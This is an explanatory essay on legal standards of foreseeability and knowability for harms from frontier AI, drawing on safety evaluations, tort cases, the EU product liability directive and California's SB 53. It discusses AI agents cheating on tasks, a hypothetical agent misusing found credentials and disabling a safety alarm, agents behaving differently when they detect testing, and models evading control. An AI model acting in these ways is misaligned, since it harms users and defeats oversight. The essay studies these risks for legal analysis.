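# Foreseeable and Knowable Risk from Frontier AI Systems: Legal Standards and the Evidence of Safety Evaluations

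## What safety evaluations are, and what it means to say a developer should have known

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and they commonly publish results when they release a system. If the system later causes harm, courts, regulators and the public go back to those tests to judge whether the company knew that this could happen and, if it did not, whether it should have known. The answer depends partly on the law and partly on what a test can show.

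A frontier model is a highly capable AI system that can do a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of its day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from the British government. Several laws instead define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of data, including much of the text on the internet, and then improve it with further techniques, such as training by reward (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An older, "narrow" model might drive a car or diagnose a disease, but not both. A frontier model can write software, answer customers, and work as an agent, forming a plan of many steps and carrying it out on a computer.

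That generality makes testing hard. A brake manufacturer can list what a brake has to do, but nobody can list everything people will ask of a frontier model, so every programme of tests covers only what someone chose to include.

### Five kinds of evidence

Capability tests measure the most that a model can do in a dangerous field, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a network. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places these tests after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds guardrails, because the model is usually most capable then. Testers may use better prompts, extra tools or further training to bring out its full ability. They should also have a particular attacker in mind, such as someone abusing ordinary access, or a thief who has copied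 the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it. Methods include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring that allow comparison between models, and red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and adapt as they go. Anthropic drew on such tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 when it said the model had abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones.

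Tests of behavioural tendencies examine how a model uses its abilities when nobody has asked it to misbehave, including whether it keeps to the limits its user set and whether it cheats when the honest route fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) has separate headings for obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and avoiding deception of users. The Forum's taxonomy has no separate category for such tests, though they matter more as models take on work as agents. Developers run them before release, sometimes with the outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic, for example, tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional protections it applies in production. The result is often a rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests other companies' models, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task,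 averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0% in November 2026.

In safeguard tests, testers try to get past a model's guardrails once they are in place. They usually use jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts built to make a model give help that it should refuse. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Such figures go out of date quickly. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating the tests whenever the developer changes the safeguards or the mix of training data, trains the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system.

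A model may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to someone trying to grow a pathogen. Researchers therefore test how much a model helps by running trials with human participants. In the Forum's example, two groups attempt steps of a protocol for making a pathogen, one with a frontier model and the other with only web search. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of what the model adds, which the field calls uplift. The Forum counts these trials among the tests to run before release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the change in a person's ability to carry out malicious tasks with a frontier model, relative to existing public tools. It also concludes that the studies so far are too sparse and too inconsistent in method to inform policy with confidence.

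Monitoring supplies the fifth kind of evidence, and it continues for as long as people use the model. Developers watch for signs of malicious use, close accounts, collect reports of incidents and in some cases pay outsiders who find flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that test conditions always differ somewhat from real use, so tests miss risks that arise in new fields and unfamiliar tasks. It also finds that there is too little monitoring and incident reporting to tell how well current practices reduce risk. Because developers keep learning about a model after release, their own records may come to show a danger that no test could have revealed beforehand.

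### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

The main public record of this testing is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe the tests and their results. OpenAI keeps its cards on a website called the Deployment Safety Hub. While a system card covers a particular release, a safety framework is a company-wide policy that lists the severe risks the company tracks, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and what the company will do when a model reaches that level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

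Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one of these frameworks. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, also provides for risk reports and covers their timing, publication, redaction and external review. A system card can then rely on the reasoning in a risk report. In the Opus 5.5 card, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low" and referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the argument.

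When redaction is allowed, the public version of a document can differ from the internal one. Anthropic, for example, described its published report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the external-facing version. The difference matters in any later dispute about what the company knew, because a court that can order disclosure may see what engineers wrote to one another as well as what the company chose to publish in a system card.

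### Known, knowable, and not knowable at the time

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an agent on 500 office tasks. In 3 of the runs, the agent comes across credentials (a password or an access key) that it has no permission to use, and uses them to finish the task. The developer releases the agent. Some months later, it does the same thing inside a customer's network and causes serious damage.

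Suppose first that an engineer read the logs, the step-by-step records of the test runs, and told her manager about the three runs in which the agent misused credentials. The company then had what lawyers call actual knowledge, which they prove with records and testimony. It knew that the agent had misused credentials in 0.6% of test runs, but not that the agent would damage this customer or any other.

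Now suppose nobody opened the logs. The automatic scorer marked all three runs as successes because the job got done, and the team looked only at the total. The company has the evidence but doesn't know it. Or suppose the company has no logs because it never ran the test, although its competitors routinely ran similar ones.

In both versions, the danger was unknown but knowable, because someone using the methods of the day could have discovered it. The developer *should* have known about it only if reasonable care would have revealed it. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. A danger can be knowable even if discovering it would have taken more effort or money than reasonable care requires. The developer seems easier to blame for unread logs, since somebody only had to read them. For the missing test, blame depends largely on how common such tests were, what they cost and how serious the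 possible harm was.

Whether a developer finds a problem also depends on how much it tests. If the agent's true rate of misuse is 0.6% and the runs are independent, a developer who stops after 100 runs has about a 55% chance of seeing no misuse. With 500 runs the chance is still about 5%, so even a careful developer can miss a real problem through bad luck.

In the last version, no method existed. The agent misuses credentials only when it judges that nobody is testing it, and no researcher has yet found a way to provoke or detect this. The danger was therefore not knowable at the time, however obvious a later technique makes it look. People will probably disagree about this version, because "no method existed" could mean that nobody anywhere had one, that nobody had published one, or only that this company had not tried any. Those are very different excuses, and courts and legislatures have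 their own tests for choosing among them.

### Looking forward and looking back

People use the word "foreseeable" for two purposes. One is planning tests, when a developer asks what might go wrong so that it can decide what to test for and guard against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists tools for this, including threat modelling (mapping how a harm could come about), scenario planning and forecasting. It states that one goal of this work is to cover risks that remain uncertain or poorly understood. A low bar for calling a risk foreseeable makes sense for that purpose, because even a remote possibility is reason enough to run a test that takes little time or money.

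When a court assigns fault, it asks whether a reasonable developer would have anticipated the harm that occurred and acted to prevent it. A hazard can easily be worth listing during planning even if leaving it unguarded would not be careless. But a developer that looks thoroughly for hazards in advance will produce a long list, and after an accident somebody will probably find something on it that resembles what went wrong.

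Looking back risks hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it was and how well others could have foreseen it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured its effect on judgments of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. Keeping an operator on the bridge through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

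One group acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 24% of them would have hired the operator. The rest acted as jurors in a trial, after a loose barge and ice had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. They were told to judge the probability on the information available when the city made its decision, and 57% held the city liable. About half of the jurors heard the judge warn against hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes. This made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard the warning held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

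In the experiment, planners and jurors received the same memorandum from the city's own disaster commission, which named flooding as a hazard of the new bridge and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. Most of the planners did not think the risk justified the money. At a trial over harm from an AI system, a line in a system card or an engineer's note about three odd runs could likewise look like a plain warning, even if it was one item among many before the harm occurred.

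The study is limited because its participants were students who decided alone, without a jury's discussion or instructions on the burden of proof. But judges may be no less prone to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports research with similar findings. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that people underestimate the likelihood of events that have not happened yet. If so, the planners' error explains some of the gap between planners and jurors. This explanation is worth taking seriously for companies that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, risk losing market share when they delay a release for more testing.

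### What people dispute

One dispute is over what the tests should cover. According to the same report, most safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and give less attention to harms such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. In the invented case, the dispute is over whether the developer had to look for misuse of credentials at all.

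People also disagree about whether the results can be trusted. A test that finds no faults is weaker evidence than it seems, because testers often miss them, especially when they have little time or access. Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, in a system card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

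People who accept the same figure of 3 in 500 can still disagree about what it means. One engineer may see a harmless shortcut, while her colleague points out that, at the same rate, a million runs in real use would include 6,000 cases of an agent taking credentials without permission. For now the developer usually settles such questions itself, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. When Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its capability thresholds, it added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

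## How courts decide whether a harm was foreseeable or a danger knowable

When a developer releases a model, it has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model then injures somebody, a court may have to review that decision. In the United States, the injured person would usually sue for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The rules vary by state, but the plaintiff generally has to prove five things: the defendant owed her a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach in fact caused the harm, the connection between them was close enough to make liability fair (proximate cause), and she suffered an injury. Courts use foreseeability to decide duty, breach and proximate cause, and it means something slightly different each time.

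### Duty, breach and proximate cause

The judge decides whether there was a duty. In the best-known case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted danger to a person where she stood. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to the world at large and that a jury should consider foreseeability as part of proximate cause.

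American courts still divide roughly along this line. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists Arizona and Wisconsin among the states that have removed foreseeability from the question of whether the defendant owed a duty. Most states have kept it there, so a judge who finds the harm unforeseeable can end the case before it reaches a jury.

The jury normally decides whether the defendant breached its duty of care. Jurors consider how likely an injury would have looked to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how bad it could have been, and what precautions were available. They go by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, so an unread log or a missing test matters most on the question of breach. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen her exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which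 two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

To decide proximate cause, jurors compare the injury with the danger that made the conduct careless. One common test is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because the chain of events was too strange, or because the victim was outside the group of people at risk. Courts have accepted some very strange chains, however. In a 1938 case that Abungu cites, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

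### How broadly to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how it is described. The agent in the earlier example took credentials without permission in 3 of 500 test runs. Suppose a water company buys it to write maintenance reports. The agent can't open a file it needs, so it finds an engineer's login and uses it. In the process it switches off an alarm on the chlorine supply, and several people fall ill.

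The victims' lawyer could describe the harm broadly, as an AI agent malfunctioning and injuring people, which everybody in the industry knew could happen. The developer's lawyer could describe it narrowly, as this agent finding this login and silencing this alarm, which nobody predicted. A description between these is that an agent that uses credentials it has no permission for may disable something people's safety depends on. The three test runs are strong evidence that the developer could have foreseen that danger, weak evidence that it could have foreseen the silencing of this alarm, and hardly necessary to show that agents can malfunction.

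Two British cases from the 1960s show judges describing harm at different levels of generality on fairly similar facts. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and it exploded, burning him badly. The explosion was a freak event, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In the English case *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker let a cover slip into a vat of molten chemicals. The heat set off a reaction that nobody then knew about, and the liquid erupted over a man nearby. A splash was foreseeable and would also have burned him, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and he lost. It is hard to find a principle that explains both results. If the judges in *Doughty* had described the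 danger as "burns from hot liquid", the injured man would presumably have won.

American courts don't agree either on how specifically to define what must be foreseeable. Cardi's 2011 study of every US jurisdiction, as summarised by Abungu, found that states split almost equally into four groups when deciding duty. Some considered whether the harm was foreseeable, some whether harm to the particular plaintiff was, and some whether the risk was, while the rest referred only to "foreseeability" without saying of what. Most states looked closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others said they asked only whether the injury fitted a general class, but they often argued about the details of the case anyway. Only a handful consistently kept to the general class.

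Scholars of AI liability mostly favor the broader description of the harm. As Abungu reports their views, Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. He would apply this test at the proximate cause stage, and he worries most about complicated alignment failures and malicious misuse. Maarten Herbosch likewise thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and he concludes that negligence law needs refinements but not an overhaul. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how courts will decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable.

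### Abungu's proposal for AI agents

Abungu would settle the description in advance, at the duty stage, for cases in which a highly autonomous agent causes personal injury and the victim sues its developer. By "highly autonomous" he means agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Courts would treat any personal injury to anyone as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of such an agent.

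The proposal's effect would depend on the state. It would change nothing in Oregon, where courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable when they consider duty. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, where courts presume a duty but let defendants defeat it on public policy grounds, the proposal would allow those arguments only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. The main change would come in states such as New York, where courts examine the particular facts before they recognise a duty. In the proposal's example, a hospital agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. A developer in such a state could currently argue that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and could win without a trial. Under the proposal, the family would only have to show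 a personal injury and a broad type of failure, and the argument about this particular error would go to the jury.

Abungu favours plaintiffs because developers created the unpredictability. Engineers always leave something out when they define a problem. Someone designing a coffee machine specifies water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and doesn't ask where the beans come from. Abungu, following Andrew Selbst and colleagues, calls these decisions abstraction choices. A developer that trains a very large neural network lets the training process determine the rules, which gives better results but leaves the developer unable to explain them. A developer that trains an agent by reward specifies what counts as success and leaves the agent to find a way to achieve it. On this view, a company that made those choices for the sake of performance shouldn't be able to escape a lawsuit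 by saying its product was unpredictable.

This is partly right, but it is a weaker argument about negligence than it seems. The transparent alternatives he lists include decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks, and he accepts that they are less accurate or harder to scale. No decision tree can do what a frontier model does. So for most of these products the alternative was not to build them, and an objection to the whole activity fits better with strict liability. The argument is much stronger when applied to the smaller choices developers routinely make, such as which tools an agent gets, whether it must ask before it uses a new login, and whether anyone keeps logs. Those choices affect how predictable the agent is, and a developer can change them and still have a product.

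Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty, arguing that liability for harms nobody could foresee won't make anyone more careful. Abungu concedes part of this but replies that courts would still consider foreseeability at the later stages, that victims need access to a remedy, and that developers might respond by choosing more transparent designs.

Such a wide category makes more or less every harm foreseeable at the duty stage, as long as the case involves personal injury and an autonomous agent. Almost anything that goes wrong with an agent is misuse, misalignment or malfunction, so a plaintiff meets the foreseeability requirement once she shows that an agent hurt her. Abungu accepts this and leaves breach and proximate cause unchanged.

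The breach element limits how generally a plaintiff can describe the danger. To prove breach, she has to say what the developer should have done differently, and the only precaution against a danger as general as "agents can injure people" is keeping the agent off the market. She will need a narrower description, such as "agents use credentials they find", which an engineer can test for or block. But if courts adopted Weil's broad reading of proximate cause together with Abungu's category for duty, breach might be the only element that imposed such a limit, and a developer's only real defence on foreseeability would be that it had taken reasonable care.

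### What reasonable care costs

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board and sunk, and the question was whether its owner should have kept an attendant there. Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P), and the size of the loss (L). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution when

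$$B < P \times L.$$

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will cause a loss of $1 billion. The expected loss is $100,000, so the developer can reasonably decline a safeguard that costs $5 million. Then a test result raises the chance to 1 in 100. The expected loss is now $10 million, and leaving out the same safeguard is negligent. The model is exactly what it was the day before, and only the developer's knowledge has changed. (This assumes that the safeguard removes the whole risk. If it only halved it, it would save $5 million on average, and the two sides would be level.)

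The formula also applies to the test. A figure of 1 in 10,000 might mean a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would create a 1 in 100 chance of the billion-dollar loss, and a 99% chance that it has no such flaw. Without a test, the developer can't tell whether the flaw is there, so it is right not to buy the safeguard. If a test always found the flaw, the developer would buy the safeguard only when the flaw was there, spending $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. The expected net saving is $5 million in 1% of cases, so the test is worth $50,000 before anyone knows the result. A test that misses half of such flaws is worth $25,000.

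On these numbers, a developer that skips a reliable $20,000 test is careless, and should have known about the flaw if there was one. If the only test that would find the flaw costs $2 million, the danger is still knowable, but the developer is not at fault for failing to know about it.

In real cases, nobody has a good source for a figure like the example's 1%. Jurors usually have no figures and have to go by a general sense of how worrying the danger was, which leaves room for the hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski measured. Some scholars also reject the formula for bodily harm. Abungu reports Keating's argument that people should avert physical injury as far as they reasonably can, even where a cost-benefit calculation would let them stop sooner.

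Still, courts have followed something like the formula when deciding how much testing a manufacturer owed. *Avoiding product liability claims*, a legal article, describes a sliding scale in which the maker owes more testing the more dangerous the product is. The article draws this from *Nicklaus v. Hughes Tool Co.*, in which a helicopter lost engine power shortly after takeoff. The federal appeals court weighed the dangers of helicopter flight against the testing the manufacturer had done.

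A developer might answer that it ran every test its competitors ran, which is useful evidence but not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Working radio receivers would have given their captains the weather forecast, but only one tug line supplied them to its crews. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. Abungu uses the same principle against the defence that everyone in the field builds opaque models.

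Custom can also count against a defendant. If the makers of rival agents routinely checked for misuse of credentials and one company didn't, a jury can infer that the check was practical and affordable. If nobody ran the check, *The T.J. Hooper* gives a plaintiff only limited help, because the radio receivers in that case were cheap and already on sale, and it is much harder to call a company careless for not using a test that nobody has built.

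### Warnings and the "known or knowable" rule

A plaintiff can also sue under strict product liability, where she has to show that a product was defective and injured her, but not that the maker was careless. The defect may be a mistake in manufacture, a bad design or a missing warning. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled in the United States, though Abungu finds courts and policymakers increasingly open to the idea.

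A manufacturer cannot warn of a danger that nobody can know about. The California Supreme Court considered this problem in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, who had worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, blamed asbestos for his lung disease. He wanted to stop the manufacturers from arguing that the danger had been undiscoverable when they sold their products. The court allowed the argument. It held that a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was "known or knowable", judged by "the generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge available" when it made and distributed the product. The court reasoned that a stricter rule would make manufacturers insurers of their products' safety.

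Although similar to negligence, this standard can produce a different result, as an example from the California Supreme Court shows. A manufacturer's own tests contradict what other scientists have found, and it reasonably decides that no warning is needed. It might escape liability in negligence, because a prudent company could have made the same decision. In strict liability, it would be liable for failing to warn of a danger known to the scientific community, whatever its own tests showed.

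An AI developer's evaluation could easily find that an agent respects access limits even though outside researchers have shown that agents of this type don't. If a court treats the model as a product, that result would be a poor defence to a claim that the developer failed to warn customers. A better defence would be to dispute that the outside finding was "generally recognized". In asbestos cases, that phrase referred to decades of medical literature. Much of what people know about frontier models comes from recent preprints, blog posts and the developers' own reports, so a court would have to decide how many such sources it takes, and how well confirmed they must be, to establish recognised knowledge.

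Other courts word the test differently. In *Feldman v Lederle*, a case about an antibiotic that turned a girl's teeth grey, New Jersey's highest court required drug makers to warn of dangers they knew or should have known about from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". This standard is closer to negligence, because a maker can argue that discovering the danger would have taken unreasonable effort. The California Supreme Court later allowed claims over prescription drugs for dangers that were known or "reasonably scientifically knowable".

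In *Anderson*, Justice Mosk called the distinction, in practice, often "a distinction without a substantial difference", since under either theory the plaintiff must show that the maker knew or should have known of the danger. Justice Broussard pointed to another theory that might spare plaintiffs this burden. California also treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and he wrote that under this test it may not matter what anyone could have known. An ordinary customer presumably does not expect an agent to use an engineer's login. But many consumers have no settled expectations about AI agents, and a court might think the question too technical for that test.

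A developer might try to protect itself by warning of everything. The California Supreme Court anticipated this too, observing that if any warning defeated liability, manufacturers would write warnings too broad to be useful. "This agent may take unintended actions," like "agents can injure people," is true but too general for a customer to act on. With a warning that the agent may use any login it can reach, the water company would at least know to keep its passwords where the agent can't get them.

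The leading authority on how hard a manufacturer must look for dangers in its product is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), another asbestos case. Clarence Borel had installed insulation from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis disabled him. Before he died, he testified that he and his fellow workers had believed the dust dissolved when it reached their lungs. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which required them to keep up with the research and test their products. It found that they had done neither, although scientific knowledge of the danger had been public for more than thirty years.

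The manufacturers could point to one reassuring study from 1945, which found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers in naval shipyards and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But as the Fifth Circuit explained, 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years to show. The study was therefore unlikely to detect it, and itself cautioned that it did not give the full picture of exposure over many years. An expert would have considered that caution along with the conclusion. An AI developer could face a similar problem if it relies on a clean result from a test too short or too easy to bring out the behaviour in question.

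Asbestos companies knew less about the danger than doctors did, so the expert standard required them to learn what others already knew. But the people who know most about a new frontier AI model usually work for the company that made it. Comparing that company with "the experts" may mean comparing it with itself and a few rivals, so the duty to test probably matters more than the duty to keep up with published research.

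That duty has limits. Bexis, who writes a law blog on drug and device cases, quotes a Pennsylvania court that refused to recognise negligent failure to test as a separate wrong. In that state, any duty to test is part of another claim, such as inadequate warning. A plaintiff there must show not only that a developer skipped a test but also how the omission led to her injury, which normally means persuading a jury that the test would have revealed something.

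### The European defence and the new directive

Under the European Union's product liability directive of 1985, an injured person doesn't have to prove fault. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product on the market didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. *The Development Risk Defence*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, gives the usual justification for this defence, that companies would otherwise hesitate to develop new products.

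The European Court of Justice explained the defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's version of the defence referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the European Commission complained that this allowed producers to be judged by normal industry practice. The court held that the standard is objective and covers the most advanced knowledge, regardless of industry practice, provided that the knowledge was accessible at the time. The court's adviser had given the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know about. The Commission lost because there was no evidence that British courts would interpret their statute differently.

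This makes it fairly clear that a developer cannot claim "no method existed" just because it had never tried a method that others had published. If a rival laboratory had found a method and kept it secret, the defence would probably still be available, because the knowledge was inaccessible. A developer whose own staff had discovered the problem would find it very hard to claim that it was undiscoverable.

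The outcome can also depend on how generally a court describes the risk. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could show which bags did. The judge held that the defence was unavailable because the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. If courts treated AI in the same way, a developer could lose the defence once researchers generally knew that models sometimes behave differently under test, even if no method could reveal this in the developer's own model. Arguably this goes too far, because the blood was a standard product with occasional bad units, whereas every copy of a model is the same and nobody knows whether any of them has the flaw. No court appears to have settled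 the point for AI.

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It keeps the development-risk defence, but the manufacturer must now show that the defect was undiscoverable both when it released the product and for as long as it kept control of it, for example by supplying updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may keep control for years, and what researchers learn in that time can count against the developer. An update that substantially modifies an older model can also bring it under the new rules.

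The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

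Only natural persons can claim under the directive, mainly for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of private data. In the water company example, the customers who fell ill could sue, but the company couldn't recover the cost of repairing its network that way and would have to rely on its contract or national law. Member states have until the same December date to pass their own statutes, which will not all be identical because the directive lets states exclude the development-risk defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg had excluded it under the old directive.

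### When the malfunction itself is evidence of fault

Plaintiffs in American negligence cases have fewer such presumptions to help them. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adopt one for AI models, a malfunction doctrine similar to an existing rule in product liability. If a model did something closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fell short of the safe performance that people are entitled to expect, the plaintiff could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

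In the water company case, the agent did something close to unauthorised access to a computer, which is a crime when a person does it intentionally. The victims could take their case to a jury without first obtaining the training records and finding the engineer's mistake. They could still lose, because the developer could present evidence of its tests and safeguards and call experts, and the jury could decide that it had done everything a reasonable company would do.

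The objection is that an accident is good evidence of carelessness only if careful people rarely have such accidents. A barrel of flour doesn't usually fall out of a warehouse window unless somebody was careless. Frontier models are different, because even a careful developer's model sometimes malfunctions, and Ramakrishnan himself calls today's models unreliable in many respects. So in many cases the malfunction will be weak evidence of carelessness. The best answer is that the developer has nearly all the evidence. Abungu notes that American courts have sometimes moved the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct deprived the plaintiff of evidence. In one of the cases he cites, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody could say how it had happened, and the hotel had to prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them. A developer that keeps no logs of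 what its agent did is in a rather similar position.

Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care so that people could recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This would help the water company recover its own losses, which Abungu's proposal does not cover.

Neither scholar's views bind American courts. Courts do often follow the summaries of law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, and the project's principles may eventually carry more weight than any single article. In Britain, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted in early 2026 on a draft about harms from AI. The draft relied mostly on existing law, including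 ordinary negligence, and started from the position that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be liable.

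## How AI laws define the risks a developer must look for

Courts decide what was foreseeable after someone has been hurt. Legislators have begun to write laws that apply before any harm occurs, so these laws have to describe the disasters a developer should consider. The main American definition of these disasters comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. New York has largely adopted this definition, and bills in Congress borrow much of its wording.

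### California's definition, clause by clause

Under the act, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. It must also come about in one of these ways:

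- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk can arise from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The definition therefore covers models that the company uses only in-house and models that thieves might copy from its servers.

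The word "foreseeable" protects a developer that misses a danger nobody could have anticipated. But under the usual legal meaning, a risk can be foreseeable even if the developer chose not to look for it. SB 53 sets no time limit or minimum probability for foreseeable risks, and it doesn't specify whose foresight counts, which could be that of the company's own staff, a competent rival or the best-informed researchers in the field. In *Anderson*, the asbestos case, the California Supreme Court chose the best available scientific knowledge as the standard for warnings, but SB 53 doesn't adopt that standard.

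The act settles much of the argument about how broadly to describe the harm. A developer has to foresee that its model could help somebody make a weapon that would hurt more than 50 people, but doesn't have to foresee who would make it or where. The harm in the water company example was too small to qualify.

"Material" is also undefined. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the act's threshold, but a developer could argue that so small a chance is immaterial. "Materially contribute" is a little easier to interpret. The model need not be the only cause, so a risk wouldn't fall outside the definition just because the attackers also needed a laboratory and a chemist.

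Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value doesn't count. This leaves some doubt about cyberattacks. An attack that stops hundreds of factories for a month may cost far more in lost sales than in ruined equipment, and lawyers could dispute whether lost sales are "damage to, or loss of, property".

The single-incident condition could exclude very large harms made up of many small ones, because the act doesn't define "incident". An agent that cheats 400,000 people out of $5,000 each has taken $2 billion. That total easily passes the threshold if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but if each fraud is a separate incident, each falls far below it.

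The list of pathways has a larger gap. Help with a weapon counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who uses a model to find weaknesses and write the malicious code, while directing the attack himself, appears to fall outside both. (There is an oddity about the crimes too. Murder requires a state of mind as well as an act, so a court would have to decide what intention to imagine for the hypothetical human.)

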